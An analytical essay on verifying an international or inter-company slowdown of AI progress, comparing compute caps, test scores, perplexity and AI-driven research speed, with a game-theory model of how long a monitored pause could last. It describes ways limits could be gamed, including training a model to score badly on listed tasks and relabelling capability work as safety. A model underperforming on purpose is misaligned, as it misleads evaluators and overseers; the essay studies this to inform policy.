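The United States could use satellites to count Soviet missile silos, but satellites cannot show how far an AI developer's research has advanced. Developers or governments that wanted to slow AI down together would first have to agree on what to measure. The four main candidates are the computing power used to train a model, the model's test scores, how well it predicts text, and how much AI speeds up AI research. All four are proxies for progress, as tonnage was for a battleship's fighting power, and a developer could stay within a limit on any of them and still advance.

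### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It is the easiest of the four to check from outside, because a large training run needs thousands of chips, a big building and a lot of electricity. When Anthropic supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, it called 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) a starting point for regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

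A fixed limit on compute weakens as developers find better methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as needing less compute to reach the same capability. Suppose two governments cap training runs at 10²⁶ operations, and methods then become three times as efficient every year. After two years, a developer can stay within the cap and still train a model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁶ operations when the governments signed.

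Limits on training compute become less effective as training methods improve, and this seems to have happened already. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ instead. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, they would offset this tenfold reduction in about two years.

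Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it for the experiments that lead to better methods. That is a reason to limit a company's total research compute instead of single training runs. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of compute a company spends on making models more capable. In their example the share falls from 66% to 20%, and about half of the company's compute goes to serving customers. A company could appear to meet such a limit by labelling some capability experiments as safety research or product work.

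### Test scores

A limit on test scores would come closer to restricting what a model can do, which is what people worry about. But scores are imprecise for the strongest models. The evaluator METR rates models by how long their hardest tasks would take a human programmer. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). If two developers had agreed on a limit of 24 hours, Anthropic could have said that its model was at half the limit, while its rival could have argued that it might be far over.

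The interval was so wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR can add harder ones, but a limit depends on showing what a model cannot do, and *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that tests are losing their ability to show this.

A developer could also lower its model's score by testing it without useful tools, giving it little time to think, or training it to do badly on the listed tasks. Only a trained model can be tested, so the developer already has the model by the time anyone finds that it is over the limit.

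### Perplexity

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers set common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Researchers inside AI companies have long used this measure.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Take a text of N tokens that the model has not seen in training, and let pᵢ be the probability it gave to the token that actually came i-th. Its log-perplexity, also called its loss, is

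L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

and its perplexity is eᴸ. Lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set, which is the company's internal code, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. A later OpenAI model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the later model. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to stop at an agreed loss until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone.

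Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute, because a more efficient pretraining method improves the score and so counts toward the limit. Pachocki gave four caveats himself:

- Developers use different test sets and train on different mixtures of data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about.
- It leaves out progress made after pretraining, including the step-by-step reasoning that greatly increased what models can do.
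- Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is inherently unpredictable. Near that floor, a small improvement could mean a large leap in ability.

The third is the most serious. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* gives the figures:

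| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* makes a similar point. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's pretraining scores changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI could have kept a pledge based on perplexity for most of that time while it developed its reasoning models.

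A developer could also make its model score worse than the model's capability warrants. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives some correct tokens zero probability, so its perplexity is infinite, although it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but a developer might also change how it divides text into tokens, or train its model to predict several tokens at once. Larsen and colleagues think it could be unclear whether such a change counts as gaming, which would make it disputed conduct in the sense used here.

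According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan also argues that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of giving models the wrong goals. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan was criticising a competitor's proposal, but Pachocki had already conceded its main weakness, and both want other measures alongside perplexity.

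Larsen and colleagues would still welcome the limit if a reasonable third party applied it. They worry more about what they call overhang. While the limit holds, researchers keep finding better training methods that they are not allowed to use at full scale. If the limit is relaxed, companies can apply all these methods at once, as can any company that breaks it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) lists this among the main objections to limiting pretraining.

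### How much AI speeds up AI research

The last candidate is closest to what Kaplan and Pachocki most want to prevent, which is AI improving itself without human oversight. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that each company report how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI's actions, and how the company divides its compute.

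These quantities are hard to measure even from inside a company. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR staff investigated at Anthropic for eleven weeks and estimated that its progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If an agreement had allowed a doubling, that estimate could not have shown whether Anthropic was complying. METR staff attributed most of the acceleration, but probably not all of it, to AI. METR's summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

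A company could appear to comply by having a person sign off on experiments that an AI designed and reporting them as human work. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research has a similar loophole, because alignment, security and safety work are exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company decides which work is exempt. The distinction is often unclear, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful.

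### Inspecting something woven into everything else

*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, explains why some technologies are harder to limit than others, based on how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones and how far the technology is integrated into the rest of the armed forces and the economy. If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need closer access to detect cheating. That access also exposes other activities if the technology is integrated into them, so agreements are hardest to reach when both conditions hold.

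An intercontinental missile in its silo is easy to recognise and sits apart from other equipment, but the same chips in an AI data centre may run a model for customers in the afternoon and train a new one at night. A limit on progress would also require inspectors to tell capability research from all other work, which is probably harder than telling military from civilian use.

The verification proposals of 2025 and 2026 try to avoid this problem by tracking chips. Under Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China would pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Each would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies could train models only in audited clusters. The two countries would also open their research to each other. Other proposals would give the parties joint control of digital keys to each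 other's AI infrastructure, so that any party could halt training elsewhere by withholding its key.

Dean and Larsen want each company to keep a log of everything it runs, recording the chips, hours, user, model and data. Auditors would sort the entries and publish the share that went to capabilities. They say a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, but extra measures could bring the error down to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company that declared 20% might really be at 26%, still far below 66%.

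Kaplan's figures raise the strongest doubt about counting chips. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Plan A would make algorithms public on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need fewer than 10²⁶ operations, much smaller clusters become dangerous. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 manages in training, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 29,000 chips for 100 days. A run of 10²⁵ takes about 2,900 chips for the same period, which would be much easier to hide. Another commenter replied that Anthropic was describing most of its models, so the strongest may have used more. That is a fair correction, but it only delays the problem if methods keep improving.

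Inspecting research instead of chips can expose a developer's secrets to its rivals, a problem Coe and Vaynman also found in arms control. If algorithms account for most of the recent progress, an inspector who reads a developer's experiments sees what a rival would most like to copy. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions in METR's report, saying that they removed confidential information that could help other developers.

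### How long a pause can last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, models how long two countries could keep an agreement to pause if they found something to count. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop capability research and keep working on safety, but either could resume capability research in secret.

The payoffs have the same letters as in the repeated game discussed earlier. In Gan's example, mutual restraint is worth C = 2.5 to each country, mutual racing R = 1.0, a successful secret advance T = 3.2, and waiting while the rival advances S = 0.6. His other quantities are:

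- w, the response window: how many months a country has to act on a secret advance before it is too late.
- m, the monitoring rate: how many times a month, on average, the monitors would discover a secret advance.
- η (eta), the cost to each country of one unit of m.

If monitors make discoveries at a steady rate m, a cheater escapes them for w months with probability e^(−mw). It then gets T. If they catch it in time, the rival restarts its own programme and the cheater gets R. A country therefore has no reason to cheat when

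C ≥ e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R.

Subtracting R from both sides and taking logarithms gives mw ≥ ln((T−R)/(C−R)). Gan calls the right-hand side ξ (xi), the temptation to break out. It is zero when cheating benefits a party no more than complying, and it grows with T. The monitoring rate m must therefore be at least ξ/w. A shorter window requires more monitoring because the monitors have less time to find the cheater.

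The countries must also be willing to pay. Each gains C−R from the pause and spends ηm on monitoring, so it will refuse if m is above (C−R)/η. A pause can hold only if the least monitoring that deters cheating is no more than the most the countries will pay for:

ξ/w ≤ (C−R)/η.

With Gan's numbers, ξ = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. He sets η at 27, so (C−R)/η = 1.5/27 = 0.0556 discoveries a month. The window must therefore be at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months.

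At the start of the pause, the follower is six months behind the leader but would need 12 months to catch up. This is because the model assumes that a follower makes most of its progress by copying, and it has less left to copy as it gets closer. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* provides some support for this assumption. It estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them.

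During the pause, both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that the follower's research capacity therefore doubles every year. The gap between the two countries' models stays the same, but the longer the pause lasts, the faster a secret programme could close it.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (discoveries a month) | Cost to each country, out of a gain of 1.5 |
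|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 |

The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but its burden on the countries would outweigh their gains from the pause. The overhang that worries Larsen and colleagues would probably make this happen sooner, because the follower in Gan's model gets more chips during the pause but doesn't develop better algorithms of its own.

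The parties can also push the date back by committing the follower to as much safety research as the leader does and having inspectors verify it. This makes mutual restraint safer and worth more to both, which raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. The shortest workable window then falls to 5.44 months, and the pause can hold until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, after which a cheater could not catch up before the planned 36-month pause ended. If monitoring costs twice as much, the pause cannot start. Speed of response also matters, since a leader that needs two months to restart loses support for the pause at month 10.9.

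Closely matched rivals do much worse. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but were still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months. A pause therefore could not begin at the baseline cost, but it could at half that cost.

Gan presents month 18.9 as an illustration. He writes that no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and strategic control. He also chose the cost of monitoring, the probabilities of catastrophe and a fixed 12-month window for detecting a cheating leader, and he took the follower's starting position from the AI Futures Project's judgments. The model assumes that monitors never raise a false alarm, although misreadings end many agreements, and that monitoring costs money but exposes no secrets.

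Gan's results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that a follower wins something decisive by overtaking a paused leader. In his simulation, however, a leader that waits out the full 36 months still reaches the most advanced level first after restarting, so a secret advance gains the follower little if only that final lead matters. The second is how dangerous a race would be. In the main example, a race ends in catastrophe 40% of the time. When Gan uses the 80% from his underlying scenario, a leader that catches the follower cheating would at first rather stay paused than race, so its threat to restart does not deter the follower. Safety research eventually makes the threat believable, and the pause can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

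Deterrence in this model is also weaker than it sounds. At the start of the pause, a secret advance would still succeed 68% of the time, and the follower holds back only because it would lose enough in the other 32% of cases. A nervous government might want a lower chance of success, but cutting it to 50% would reduce each country's payoff by 1.56, slightly more than the whole gain from the pause.

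The argument that the window shrinks is more convincing than the specific dates. If chips and ideas keep accumulating while model development is paused, a check that is fast enough in the first year may be too slow in the third. The parties could agree from the start to tighten monitoring on a schedule or to set an earlier restart date.

### Relaxing the limit and leaving it

Most people who propose a limit on AI expect it to end. Finke found no earlier treaty that spelled out when its purpose had been met, and he asks how an AI agreement could do better. He assumes a cap on training compute that the parties raise in steps, and calls the trigger for each step a relaxation condition. He would judge a condition mainly by whether it reflects the real risk, and then by how much freedom it leaves governments, how easily they can check it, and whether earlier treaties have used something similar.

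Every condition for lifting a limit has drawbacks. A fixed expiry date is easy to check, but developers who expect the limit to lapse will spend the last months preparing to race. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but a government worried about mass unemployment and a council worried about rogue AI may disagree over when the danger has passed. Pachocki's proposal would relax the limit after a milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning, but a developer eager to continue would probably be the first to announce that it had one.

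Finke recommends a fixed period and a new organisation, set up at the start, to specify the conditions for safe development afterwards. This lets the parties sign before anyone knows what safe development requires. But the bargaining experiments described earlier suggest setting the conditions sooner, since people interpret evidence more fairly before they know which side they are on. By the time the organisation writes its conditions, every government will know which ones favour its own companies. It would help if the parties at least settled the organisation's membership and voting rules when they sign.

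Finke would also let a party withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. This is meant for a case where a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so parties that gave notice when building began could still stay ahead. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in an earlier study of 86 international agreements.

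Anthropic's disclosure weakens this reasoning. If an outsider can train a dangerous model in an existing data centre, the parties will have no construction site to watch and perhaps much less than four months' warning. But a shorter notice period for withdrawal would give the remaining parties less time to respond to a party that leaves for its own advantage. The parties could keep the four months' notice for ordinary withdrawal and add an escape clause that lets everyone exceed the cap at once if they jointly find that an outsider has exceeded it.

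### When the parties are companies

The parties Gan considers are countries, and their payoffs include strategic control, so his numbers don't apply to Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of his quantities have rough equivalents for companies, but companies differ from countries in ways that would change the values.

Employees move between AI companies, while a scientist in a secret state programme can rarely take a job with the other side. Thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies then take more interest in the practices. Other information presumably spreads the same way. Many employees also favour restraint. Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* reports that more than 1,300 employees at American frontier companies signed a letter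 asking the government to support tools for pacing. A company that secretly broke a pact would have to trust all the staff involved to keep quiet.

When employees move between rival developers, each developer can monitor the other with little effort, but the employees also take methods with them, which helps a rival catch up and leaves less time to respond. This movement probably helps detection more than copying, because one talkative employee can reveal that a training run exists, while copying the run takes several people who understood it.

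Investors put pressure on AI companies not to slow down. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Its prospectus warned that safety measures could slow its gains relative to competitors. But a listed company also has to be careful about what it tells investors. The prospectus, filed in October, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in pretraining. Tech Trenches is scornful of Anthropic's announcement but accepts that the company did change something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Governments make no comparable statements about their weapons programmes.

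A government can also force companies to hand over their logs, admit auditors and pay fines for lying, but no one can force a great power to do these things. A law would remove much of the consent problem in Gan's model, where either country can refuse to pay for monitoring.

But a national law does not bind developers in other countries. Amodei wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. ChinaTalk argues more optimistically that Chinese developers would also slow down if they had fewer new American models to learn from. If that is right, the United States could regulate its own companies without waiting for an agreement with China.

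Companies also have to sell their models, so rivals and independent testers can measure a new one within days of its release, whereas no army lets its rivals test a new missile. But the released model may be well behind the company's best internal one. When METR looked only at Anthropic's public models, one could argue that progress had not sped up apart from one jump. The acceleration became clear once METR included the internal models. If companies restrain themselves by holding back releases, as Musk suggested and Anthropic has partly done, their rivals will know even less about their best models.
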